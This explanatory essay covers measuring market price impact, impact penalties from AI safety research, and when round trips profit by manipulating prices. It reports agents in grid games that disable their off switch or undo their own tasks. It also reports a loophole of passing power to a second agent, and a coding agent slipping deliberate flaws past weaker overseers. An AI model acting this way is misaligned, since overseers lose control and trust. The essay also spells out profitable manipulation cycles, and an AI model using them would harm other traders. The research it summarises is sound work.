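The most direct way to separate impact from forecasting is to trade at random. Capital Fund Management did this in 2010 and 2011. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) reports that these random trades had a short-term impact indistinguishable from that of the firm's ordinary trades, whose impact was similar to that of other traders' trades. This is the best evidence that good forecasts don't explain most of the measured impact. But the firm never published the experiment in full, and the comparison covers only the short term.

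Such experiments are expensive because the trader has to pay for the impact. For example, if a $50 stock trades 5 million shares a day with a daily volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the volume is worth $2.5 million. Under the square-root law with Y = 1, that order costs about $3,300 in impact on average. The 400 orders needed for a clear estimate would cost about $1.3 million, and each would also move the price for everyone else.

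Firms more often randomise how they trade than whether they trade. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (2017) analyses a year of experiments that randomly assigned orders in ten futures markets to a human trader or a computer. The experiments show which method costs less, but not how far either moved the price compared with placing no order.

Researchers also study orders placed for reasons unrelated to forecasts. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2016) used more than 400,000 orders from portfolio transitions, in which an institution moves its investments from one manager to another. Other studies use changes in the membership of a stock index, which force some funds to buy.

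van der Beck, Bretscher and Fu (2025), in *A Bound on Price Impact and Disagreement*, get by without any such event. They start from the fact that prices swing widely while investors' holdings change fairly little. Either investors nearly always change their minds together, or small shifts in demand move prices a lot. Their lower bound on impact is

M ≥ (σₚ/σ_q) √(1/ρ − 1)

M is the percentage change in the price when demand shifts by 1%. σₚ and σ_q are the volatilities of prices and of investors' holdings, and ρ measures how far investors' demand moves together. Nobody can observe ρ, so the estimate uses how far analysts' earnings forecasts move together as an approximation. For the average US stock, this gives a bound on M of 0.75 or 1.25, depending on the type of forecast. The bound can be used to judge how sensitive a market is, but it can't be used to identify which investor moved the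 price.

### Recovering parameters that are already known

In a simulation, we can check an estimate against the true value. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market in which permanent impact grows with trading speed raised to the power 0.1. They generated 500 or 5,000 orders, each traded at a constant speed over 21 steps, and estimated the parameters with a method adapted from Almgren and colleagues. They used three volatility levels, the highest based on Microsoft shares in April 2018.

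The table shows the estimated exponents, with standard errors in brackets. The true value is always 0.1.

| Volatility | 500 orders | 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| High (0.0168) | 0.99 (1.88) | 0.26 (0.61) |
| Medium (0.0030) | 0.79 (0.94) | 0.48 (0.22) |
| Low (0.0020) | 0.20 (0.31) | 0.15 (0.10) |

At high volatility, 500 orders provide almost no information about the exponent. The procedure searched only between 0 and 1, and its estimate was near 1. Trading ten times as fast multiplies the permanent impact by only 1.26 with the true exponent, but by almost ten with the estimated one. Even with 5,000 orders, the estimated coefficient for temporary impact was three times its true value.

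At medium volatility, 5,000 orders gave an exponent of 0.48, with a standard error of 0.22. An analyst who saw only that result could easily conclude that the market follows a square-root law when it doesn't. The Tokyo study is much more convincing because it had over 100,000 metaorders for each stock and Sato and Kanazawa tested their method on simulated prices with a known exponent.

Tsaknaki and colleagues also gave the estimation an advantage that no real trader has, since it used the correct equations and only the numbers were unknown. (They went on to test whether a learning agent could manipulate the same market without knowing the equations.)

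An agent may be just as uncertain about its own influence. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, simulated several AI traders learning in one market, partly because they thought it nearly impossible to determine such traders' influence from market data alone. Each trader experimented with different orders as it learned, which added noise to the prices the others were learning from. None could separate its own impact from that noise. When the traders had more money to invest, they correctly put a smaller share of it at risk, but they didn't reduce the share enough.

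### A hundred small agents

Even with the exact formula, we couldn't always say how much of a price change belongs to each trader. Bucci and colleagues studied 7.7 million metaorders from US institutional investors between 2007 and 2010. They asked whether the impacts of simultaneous metaorders add up, or whether the price depends only on the net order flow. The second fitted best. The average price change followed the square root of total purchases minus total sales, regardless of how many investors were behind them. (Even the best fit explained only 0.35% of the variation in daily price changes.)

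Suppose a hundred agents each want to buy 0.01% of the day's volume in a share with a volatility of 2%, and the constant Y in the square-root law is 1. If only one of them trades, and everyone else's orders balance, the law gives a price rise of 2% × √0.0001, or 0.02%. If all hundred trade, they buy 1% of the volume and the price rises by 0.2%. If only 99 trade, the rise is 0.199%, so the last agent adds only about 0.001%.

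The agents' individual effects don't add up to the total. If each of a hundred agents would raise the price by 0.02% on its own, the sum is 2%, ten times the actual rise of 0.2%. If we instead count what each agent adds to the other ninety-nine, the sum is 0.1%, half the actual rise. We could divide the rise equally, giving each agent 0.002%. These shares add up correctly, but they don't measure how different the price would have been if a particular agent had stayed out.

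Now suppose fifty of the agents buy and fifty sell. The price doesn't move, but it would have moved by 0.02% if any one of them had stayed out. The same small order can therefore have twenty times as much influence on one day as on another, depending only on what the other agents do.

A limit applied to each agent separately can therefore fail to limit their combined effect. If a regulator capped each agent's impact at 0.05%, all hundred would comply, whether the regulator measured each agent's impact alone or what it added to the impact of the rest. Together they would still move the price by four times the cap.

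These figures come from applying the law outside the range where it works best. Bucci and colleagues found that it held fairly well for orders between 0.1% and 10% of the day's volume, but for smaller orders the measured impact was closer to linear in order size. For the smallest orders, the impact levelled off at a positive value instead of falling to zero. They attribute this to institutions often trading in the same direction on the same day. A tiny purchase then appears to move the price, when most of the movement comes from other buyers.

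### What a regulator could charge for

With enough records, we can estimate the average effect of orders of a given size in a given market. The estimate is better for the peak effect than for whatever remains weeks later. We can't measure the effect of a single order, because we can't observe what the price would have been without it and there is nothing to average over.

By Almgren and Chriss's round numbers, the fund's sale of 458,000 shares on its first day pushed the price down by about $1.15, enough for the lender to take the owner's shares. The square-root law gives an average drop of 14 to 29 cents for the same sale, depending on Y, which would have left the price well above $49. So whether the fund appears to have caused the owner's loss depends on which model a court believes. The share's price ordinarily moves too much in a day for that day's price to show which model is right.

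A regulator could still charge the fund for the average effect of a sale that size, much as an insurer charges drivers for the average risk of drivers like them. But the averages come mostly from traders who were trying to keep their impact small. A trader who wanted to move the price would trade when few others were trading and an order had the most effect. A charge based on the average would probably be too low for that trader.

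## How do AI safety researchers define and penalise impact?

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward according to how much the agent changes its environment. Charging a fund for the average effect of its sale on the share price would be one example. AI safety researchers have worked on such penalties since about 2015, mostly with agents in small simulated worlds. Those worlds have no share price, so the researchers first had to decide what counts as a change.

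Most of their proposals take this form:

total reward = r − β d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world, and s′ is the baseline state the designers compare it with. The function d measures the distance between the two states, and β sets how heavily to penalise that distance.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate the choice of β with a vase and an omelette. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase even if that takes slightly longer, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. If the shortcut through the vase is worth 1 unit of reward, the omelette is worth 50, and breaking either the vase or the eggs carries a penalty of 5, the robot will walk around the vase and make the omelette. A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, however large its reward.

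### Comparing worlds with and without the AI

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) considered a much more powerful AI, which might shut down the internet if told to filter spam. The list of things to forbid grows with the AI's power, so they proposed limiting its total effect instead. The AI maximises u − μR, where u measures how well it does its task, R measures its impact and μ is the weight given to impact.

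Their baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To give that world a real probability, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X stands for the signal getting through and ¬X for the signal failing. They would then describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated readings, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one possible set of values for all the readings, the impact is

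R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

The AI estimates these probabilities itself. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that with enough readings, the AI could not gain much power without changing some of them.

R counts only predictable changes. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter, who then happens to swing a close election. The effect is enormous, but the AI could not have predicted it, so the AI's impact counts as low.

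This makes the measure lenient towards effects that are small compared with the noise. For example, a sale might lower a share's closing price by 25 cents when the price moves by 95 cents on an ordinary day. If daily price changes follow a normal distribution, the sale changes the probability of any particular closing price, to the nearest cent, by at most 0.0007. R is therefore close to zero, even though other sellers lose 25 cents a share. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that many low-impact AIs could have a large effect together. Similarly, a hundred agents can each stay below a cap on price impact and together still move the price.

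An AI that changed nothing would be useless, so researchers also propose exemptions. In one example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a stock is chosen at random. The designers compare worlds with the AI on and off, but only those in which the chosen stock goes on to beat all the others. A random choice does that one time in a thousand. The AI may make this success much more likely, but the rest of the world should look as it would after a lucky guess.

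### Interference and offsetting

Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments. Krakovna and colleagues built small grid games to show how a badly chosen baseline makes an agent misbehave.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. In one game, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a customer, while the agent only has to reach a certain square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt to avoid a penalty. Researchers call this interference because the agent prevents changes that other people are making.

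The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to touch it. But in another game, a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. In the inaction world the vase breaks. After collecting its reward, the agent is still penalised for as long as the vase is intact, so it puts the vase back on the belt. When an agent undoes the effects of its own task like this, it is called offsetting.

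The stepwise inaction baseline, from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalised once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. Comparing the two worlds only immediately after the action misses delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The remedy is to simulate both worlds forward, with the agent doing nothing further, and compare those futures.

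Krakovna and colleagues scored each agent from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the best possible. With their preferred distance measure, the starting-state baseline scored 0 in the sushi game and the inaction baseline scored 0 in the vase game. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi game and 0.98 in the vase game, so using the wrong baseline was worse than using no penalty. The stepwise baseline did well in both games. For each game, Krakovna and colleagues picked the β that worked best according to a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. Someone deploying a real agent wouldn't have that measure, so these scores somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice.

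### The same baselines for a seller

None of these papers works through a trading case, so this example is only an illustration. An agent has to sell a million shares in equal daily blocks from Monday to Friday, and the share price starts at $50. Each block permanently lowers the price by 5 cents, based on Almgren and Chriss's round numbers. The example ignores temporary impact and random price movements. On Wednesday, good news about the company raises the price by $1. The agent receives its reward on Friday if it has sold everything, and every evening it receives a penalty proportional to the gap between the closing price and the baseline.

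| | Closing price | Gap from starting price | Gap from no-trade price | Gap from price without that day's sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $49.95 | 5 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Tuesday | $49.90 | 10 cents | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Wednesday | $50.85 | 85 cents | 15 cents | 5 cents |
| Thursday | $50.80 | 80 cents | 20 cents | 5 cents |
| Friday | $50.75 | 75 cents | 25 cents | 5 cents |
| Next Monday | $50.75 | 75 cents | 25 cents | 0 |

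If the baseline is the starting price, the agent is penalised when good news raises the price. It can reduce the penalty on Wednesday by selling faster, which holds the price down while other traders push it up. After bad news it would have a reason to stop selling, or even to buy. In both cases it trades against other traders and slows the price's adjustment to what the company is worth.

If the baseline is the price path without the agent's trades, the agent isn't penalised for price changes caused by news. But the price stays 25 cents below that path after Friday, so the penalty continues. The agent can close the gap by buying back the million shares on Monday. It would already have collected its reward, and the fund would again own the shares it wanted to sell.

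The stepwise baseline compares the price with what it would be if the agent stopped trading now. The penalty is 5 cents a day for five days and then zero, so the agent has no reason to buy the shares back. The penalty also doesn't depend on how long the price stays down, although everyone who sells the following week gets 25 cents less per share. A daily cap would be even weaker, because an agent allowed to move the price by 5 cents a day could lower it by a dollar in 20 trading days.

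The penalty can also miss delayed effects. Suppose Monday's sale lets a lender seize somebody's shares, and the lender sells them on Tuesday. Tuesday's baseline already includes the resulting fall in price. A forward simulation on Monday would catch that fall only if it included the loan.

The agent can observe only the starting price and would have to estimate the other two baselines.

### What the agent can still reach

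The baseline settles what to compare the world with, but the designers also need a measure of distance. One option is to ask how easily the agent could return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, the maximum is over all the agent's possible strategies, and γ is a number equal to 1 or slightly below it. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

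A penalty of 1 − R(s; s′) is too crude. Once an agent has broken one vase it can't return to the baseline, so it pays the maximum and has no reason to spare the next one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all possible states:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. For example, a world might have two vases and 100 states, with 25 states for each of the four combinations of intact and broken vases. With γ = 1, breaking one vase makes 50 states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both makes 75 unreachable, so the penalty is 0.75.

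A third game tests this. The agent has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it stays for good, or sideways, which takes slightly longer. The crude penalty scored 0 with every baseline because it penalised both moves by the maximum amount. Relative reachability scored close to 1 with every baseline.

### What the agent could still achieve

Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect on goal i, from then on, if it took action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward is

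R(s, a) − λ Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Turner and colleagues reason that breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the important one the designer forgot to specify. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals may therefore happen to preserve its ability to pursue the forgotten one too.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. Suppose an agent is about to be switched off permanently unless it disables the switch. Disabling it would increase what the agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues found in tests that, under the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when either measure counted only losses. They add that a penalty on gains can also hinder useful changes.

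Turner and colleagues tried the method in five grid games, with 30 random auxiliary goals and λ = 0.67. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, and a side effect incurred a hidden deduction of 2. The full method avoided the side effect in all five games, and in the crate game it needed as few as five random goals to do so. An ordinary learning agent trapped a crate in a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. Relative reachability, which they ran with the inaction baseline and a penalty only on losses, failed the off-switch and vase games.

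These results relied on a perfect model of each game, which the agent used to look nine steps ahead. A version that lacked this model looked only one step ahead and disabled its off switch. It calculated a penalty of 1 for doing so, when the full loss from shutdown was about 250.

### Penalising a trader for getting richer

*Towards a New Impact Measure*, the essay in which Turner sets out this method, counts any improvement in the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals as impact. Money helps with most goals, so the method would penalise a trader for making any. This follows from the definition, but the published experiments don't include a trader.

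Suppose what a trader can achieve on each auxiliary goal is proportional to its wealth. A trade that raises its wealth by 2% then changes every Qᵢ by 2%, and the penalty is 0.02λ. A 2% loss incurs the same penalty. A trade that breaks even but moves the price by 5% incurs no penalty, unless one of the auxiliary goals depends on that price. The penalty depends on changes in the trader's own wealth, but the people it is supposed to protect care about the price. Hall's two imaginary programs, Val, which corrects mispriced assets, and Flo, which profits from disruption, would receive the same penalty if they made the same profit.

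Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, relay an argument by Armstrong that an agent can avoid a penalty on its own gains in power by creating a second agent and letting that one gain power instead. A trading program could do much the same by passing its forecasts to another program. Penalising only losses closes this loophole but brings back the off-switch problem.

### SafeLife

The grid games had a few dozen states at most, and relative reachability requires calculations for every pair of states. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore built SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) they wrote that both measures needed more research before anyone could use them in games that large.

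Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli made the attempt a year later in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Their agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, but the reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. They measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how those cells would have developed without the agent. They used one auxiliary goal instead of many random ones. The agent first explored at random, a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number, and that number became the auxiliary reward.

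The table compares this agent with the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create cells among more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% |

It is encouraging that a goal with no information about green cells protected them at all, and with little loss of reward. But the agents were playing the same levels they had trained on, and the results vary with the levels. On another set of levels for the first task, the agent earned 98% of the reward and caused just over half of the side effects.

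Turner and colleagues also tested a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. An agent with this penalty protected the green cells better in two of the tasks where nothing else was changing, but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing, which shows in practice the problem with a starting-state baseline.

The method had odd features that nobody has fully explained. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, although Turner and colleagues had expected the opposite based on the earlier games. The penalty weight was also useful only in a narrow range. A weight of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values stopped it from moving.

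### Objections

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that the remaining problems are more fundamental than tuning. They first question the assumption that doing nothing is safe. A car on a motorway crashes if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, the stepwise baseline would not penalise a driving agent for spilling coffee in the car. A trading agent that has sold one holding but not yet bought its replacement is in a similar position, because stopping then could leave the fund badly exposed.

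They also argue that offsetting is sometimes desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, or the wind may knock over a vase. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to close the door but also to put the other vase back on the belt, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither. For a seller, closing the door might mean cancelling leftover orders, while putting the vase back would mean repurchasing the shares.

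One proposed fix for offsetting is to keep rewarding the agent while its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects, that many tasks never reach a finished state, and that the agent would gain a reason to avoid shutdown. They prefer to identify which effects follow from completing the task and prevent the agent from undoing those effects but not others. No such method existed for tasks without a clear end point.

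Another objection is that impact penalties work poorly in chaotic environments, where any action soon changes almost everything. A heavy penalty makes the agent do nothing, and a light one fails to separate harmless changes from serious ones. Markets are somewhat chaotic, since one order can change what many other programs do next. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein did, instead of two particular histories. This would avoid penalising the agent for noise, but it may also miss a real effect hidden in the noise, as the 25-cent example shows.

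Choosing the weight is also hard. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a very high weight and lowering it until the AI did something useful, but they warned that a single step might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Lindner and colleagues agree, and suggest better tools for testing, such as running a trading AI on historical data before using it. That test works poorly for price impact, because recorded prices don't react to the agent's orders.

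### Does impact depend on what people value?

Turner's essay argues that impact has a simple core that doesn't depend on human preferences. We call an event bad when it makes us less able to achieve our goals. Without the value judgement, impact is any change in the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals are. Random goals worked in the grid games and SafeLife, which supports this view.

Lindner and colleagues reply with the example of a chemical plant. Its controller receives a reward for production and a penalty for the total mass of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of highly toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. No weight on the penalty fixes this, because the penalty depends on the waste's mass, while people care about its toxicity. A designer could choose auxiliary goals that distinguish toxic waste from harmless waste, but would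 then have to specify what people value, which the penalty was meant to avoid.

Naiff and Goel make the same point with an example from Armstrong. An AI's actions might slightly unbalance the Earth and shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. Attainable utility preservation avoids this version of the problem, because a shifted orbit would hardly affect what the AI could achieve. But killing everyone might hardly affect what it could achieve either, if the AI didn't need people for any of its auxiliary goals.

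Naiff and Goel think impact is easier to specify than values. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland had a large impact, even though they would have disagreed about whether it was good. When people do disagree about impact, a designer can use the highest estimate, because an overestimate only makes the agent more cautious.

According to Schimpf and Fluri in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, none of the methods can distinguish a helpful large change from a harmful one, so they would also stop an AI from preventing a disaster. A reader suggested that the AI could ask a human supervisor before any such action. The reply was that almost every decision involves some conflict between goals, so the supervisor might end up making nearly all of them, and might not understand a capable system's plans.

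Markets suggest that both sides are partly right. People can measure price impact without agreeing on what is good, but only because they have already agreed to measure the price.

### Recent work and language models

Work since 2025 has used impact penalties mainly as one component of a larger safety system. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives in order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The objectives' weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a breach of the other four. Designers therefore don't have to search for a weight that balances impact against usefulness.

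Nayebi also adapts attainable utility preservation to agents that can't observe the whole world, a gap that Schimpf and Fluri had pointed out. The penalty becomes the average change in what the agent expects on k auxiliary goals:

(1/k) Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Nayebi proves that in a one-step game with an off switch, the agent's best strategy is always to wait for the human's approval. The proof assumes that the designers have specified the agent's five objectives correctly. A further theorem bounds the chance of failure when the agent has learned these objectives with small errors.

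Other researchers describe caution to a language model in words rather than with a formula. The training text in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) portrays an AI that is "naturally conservative" and tries to cause fewer unexpected side effects.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested a numerical penalty on language-model agents. Several weaker models, the overseers, score each action that a stronger model is considering. The penalty for action a is the total difference between their scores for a and their scores for a safe default action a₀:

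Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The system chooses the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), where U is the stronger model's own rating. After each step, it adds η(ℓ − α) to λ. The loss ℓ is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate the designer will accept, and η is the step size. With α = 0.10 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps therefore offset one violation, which keeps the long-run violation rate at about one in ten.

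They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each watching for a different kind of wrongdoing. The default action was the available one with the fewest violations. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

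| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, violations fell by about two fifths with no clear loss of reward, since the difference between 55.5 and 54.0 is well within the variation between runs. Stricter targets reduced reward more. In a second test, weaker overseers also limited how often a coding agent slipped deliberate flaws into software, though the system solved fewer problems.

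This penalty has the same form as attainable utility preservation, but it depends on human values because the overseers judge harm and honesty. The default action is the least objectionable one instead of no action, which avoids the problem of the unattended car. The violation counts came from further calls to Sonnet 4.5, so they are only as reliable as that model's judgement.

Overman and Bayati note that the method controls a long-run average, which makes it a poor safeguard against rare catastrophes. It also requires feedback after each action on whether that action did harm. In a text adventure, another model can provide this feedback based on the text of the scene. For a trading agent, somebody would have to judge the harm done by individual orders, whose separate effects nobody can measure.

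## When can a trader profit from its own effect on the price?

Moving the price usually costs a trader money. If it always did, nobody would need to judge a trading agent's individual orders. But a trader who has pushed the price up might be able to sell everything before it falls back. Whether this is profitable depends on how the price responds to trades of different sizes and speeds, and on what else the trader gains when the price moves.

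### Round trips

A round trip is a sequence of trades that starts and ends with no holding. If the trader has no information about where the price is heading, movements in the unaffected price neither help nor hurt on average, so any expected profit must come from the trader's own price impact. Huberman and Stanzl studied when such profits are possible in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004). Later work follows them in using "price manipulation" to mean a round trip with a positive expected profit. The legal term is broader and often depends on intent.

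Huberman and Stanzl showed that if impact is permanent and doesn't vary over time, it has to be proportional to trade size. Any other rule allows a series of trades whose expected profit is unlimited, even relative to the risk. Temporary impact can take other forms.

### When impact is proportional to trade size

A model by Tsaknaki and colleagues shows where the profit comes from. It is the Almgren–Chriss model, except that permanent impact can be curved. If the trader buys vₜ units in period t (a negative number for a sale), the market price S and the price the trader pays, S̃, are

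Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + f(vₜ) + noise

S̃ₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + κvₜ

The function f gives the permanent impact and κ sets the temporary impact. Over T periods, the expected profit from a round trip is

E = −Σ f(vₜ)(vₜ₊₁ + … + v_T) − κΣvₜ²

The first sum is the effect of each trade on the price of all later ones. The second is the temporary cost.

Suppose permanent impact is a straight line, f(v) = θv. The first sum then contains the product θvₛvₜ for every pair of trades. Because the trades add up to zero, the square of their total is also zero, so the products vₛvₜ over all pairs must add up to −½Σvₜ². This gives

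E = (θ/2 − κ) Σvₜ²

Every round trip makes money if κ is less than θ/2, and none does otherwise. In the simplest case, the trader buys one unit and then sells it. The trader pays κ more than the starting price, and the purchase raises the market price by θ. The sale then brings in θ − κ more than the starting price, for a profit of θ − 2κ.

With Almgren and Chriss's round numbers for a $50 share and daily trading, κ is 20 times the threshold. A trader who bought 100,000 shares one day and sold them the next would expect to lose $47,500, plus $12,500 in fixed costs, so someone with no other interest in the price has no reason to push it.

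This protection depends on impact staying the same over time. Palmari, Lillo and Eisler (2024), in *Optimal execution in a time-varying environment*, found the same threshold for constant impact, but showed that checking it separately in each period isn't enough when impact varies. For example, suppose buying one unit in the morning costs 1.6p more than the starting price and permanently raises the price by 3p. In the afternoon, selling one unit brings in 1.1p less than the price at that time and permanently lowers the price by 2p. Both periods pass the test, since 1.6 is more than half of 3 and 1.1 is more than half of 2. Yet a trader who buys in the morning and sells in the afternoon pays 1.6p above the starting price and receives 3p − 1.1p = 1.9p above it, a profit of 0.3p. Palmari and colleagues estimated that both kinds of impact varied considerably during the day for Microsoft shares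 in June 2021.

### When impact is curved

Tsaknaki and colleagues study permanent impact of the form f(v) = θv^δ for purchases, with the sign reversed for sales. They set δ = 0.1, θ = 0.0001, κ = 0.0003 and T = 21.

If the trader can use only one buying speed and one selling speed, the best plan is to make 18 purchases of about 0.184 units each, then three sales of about 1.10 units each. The table shows the result of applying their formulas to this plan. It assumes a starting price of 1, so a change of 0.0001 is one basis point, or a hundredth of a percent.

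| | 18 purchases | 3 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each trade | 0.184 | 1.10 |
| Permanent price change from each trade | +0.84 basis points | −1.01 basis points |
| Temporary cost per unit | 0.55 basis points | 3.3 basis points |
| Average trading price, compared with the start | +7.7 basis points | +10.9 basis points |

Each sale is six times as large as a purchase but moves the price only 1.2 times as far. The 18 small purchases raise the price by about 15 basis points, and the three large sales lower it by only 3. The trader pays a higher temporary cost for selling quickly, but still sells at a better average price than it paid. The expected profit is about 0.00104. At the end the trader holds nothing, and the price is 12 basis points higher than it would have been without the trades.

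If large trades moved the price more than in proportion to their size, the trader could profit by buying quickly and selling slowly. The effects of purchases and sales on the price are guaranteed to cancel out only if impact is proportional to trade size.

Raising κ makes this manipulation smaller but doesn't prevent it. The gain grows as trade size to the power 1.1 and the temporary cost as trade size squared, so the gain exceeds the cost whenever the trades are small enough. Because the cost grows faster, it also limits the profit, and doubling every trade in the example would turn the profit into a small loss.

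The profit is also tiny compared with the risk. At the highest volatility that Tsaknaki and colleagues tested, the result of one round trip has a standard deviation about 140 times its expected profit. The trader would need about 80,000 round trips to be reasonably sure from the profits alone that the plan worked. A fixed cost of 1.6 basis points per unit traded would cancel the expected profit.

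The degree of curvature matters even more. Almgren and colleagues used Citigroup's orders to estimate an exponent of 0.891 for permanent impact. With that exponent and everything else unchanged, the best plan with two speeds would earn less than a billionth as much, so a trader can have almost nothing to gain from an impact function that is exploitable in theory.

### When impact fades

Transient impact raises the same problem. Suppose that trading at speed v moves the price by v^δ, and that the effect fades over time as 1/t^γ. Buying Q shares at a constant speed for a time T then leaves the price higher by an amount proportional to

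(Q/T)^δ × T^(1−γ) = Q^δ × T^(1−δ−γ)

If δ + γ is less than 1, the same purchase moves the price further when it takes longer. A trader can then profit by buying slowly and selling quickly, because the slow purchase raises the price more than the quick sale lowers it. *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact* (Gatheral, 2010) derives the condition that rules this out, δ + γ ≥ 1. It also shows that exponential fading, a common assumption, is compatible only with proportional impact.

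When δ and γ are both one half, the time T drops out and the impact is proportional to √Q. This matches the square-root law, including the finding that an order's impact hardly depends on how long the order takes to execute. These values also satisfy Gatheral's condition, so they looked like a way to fit the data without allowing manipulation. Bouchaud wrote in the survey of price impact that manipulation is impossible when the condition holds.

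Gatheral's condition and a second one, γ ≥ 0.415, are necessary for preventing manipulation but not sufficient. In *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact*, Curato, Gatheral and Lillo (2014) used a computer to search for the cheapest way to buy a fixed number of shares, using only values that satisfied both conditions. The best plans alternated long periods of slow selling with short bursts of intense buying, and some had a negative expected cost, so the trader would on average be paid to buy.

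Lee (2026), in *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models*, settled the question in September. If the price responds to trading speed along any curve, and the effect of each trade then fades, some round trip makes money. This holds for essentially any pattern of fading. The only safe response is a straight line. (Lee also points out that the 0.415 bound comes from a different impact function, so it was never a general requirement for this one.)

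The proof uses a repeatable cycle of trades that raises the price. Suppose impact is the square root of trading speed. A trader buys one share a minute for four minutes, then sells all four in the fifth, which returns its holding to zero. Each minute of buying pushes the price up by 1 unit, for a total of 4, while the minute of selling pushes it down by only √4, or 2. Each cycle therefore leaves the price 2 units higher, before any of this impact fades.

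The trader can keep the price up while holding almost nothing by repeating very short cycles of buying and selling. The cycles cost little because the purchases and sales in each are at nearly the same price. The trader buys a small stake before starting this pump and sells it just after. If the price response were linear, the trade in the fifth minute would push the price down by 4 and the pump would have no effect.

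For the pair that matches the square-root law, Lee gives an explicit profitable plan with 129 stages. The trader sells slowly, and in the last 30% of the time interrupts the selling with 64 bursts of buying, each about 52 times as fast as the selling. No round trip with only two stages makes money in this model, so someone who tested only simple strategies and found that they all lost money could easily conclude, wrongly, that no round trip is profitable.

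The theorem leaves out other trading costs. A bid-ask spread together with a temporary cost that grows with trading speed can remove the profit if both are large enough.

### Models in which the pump fails

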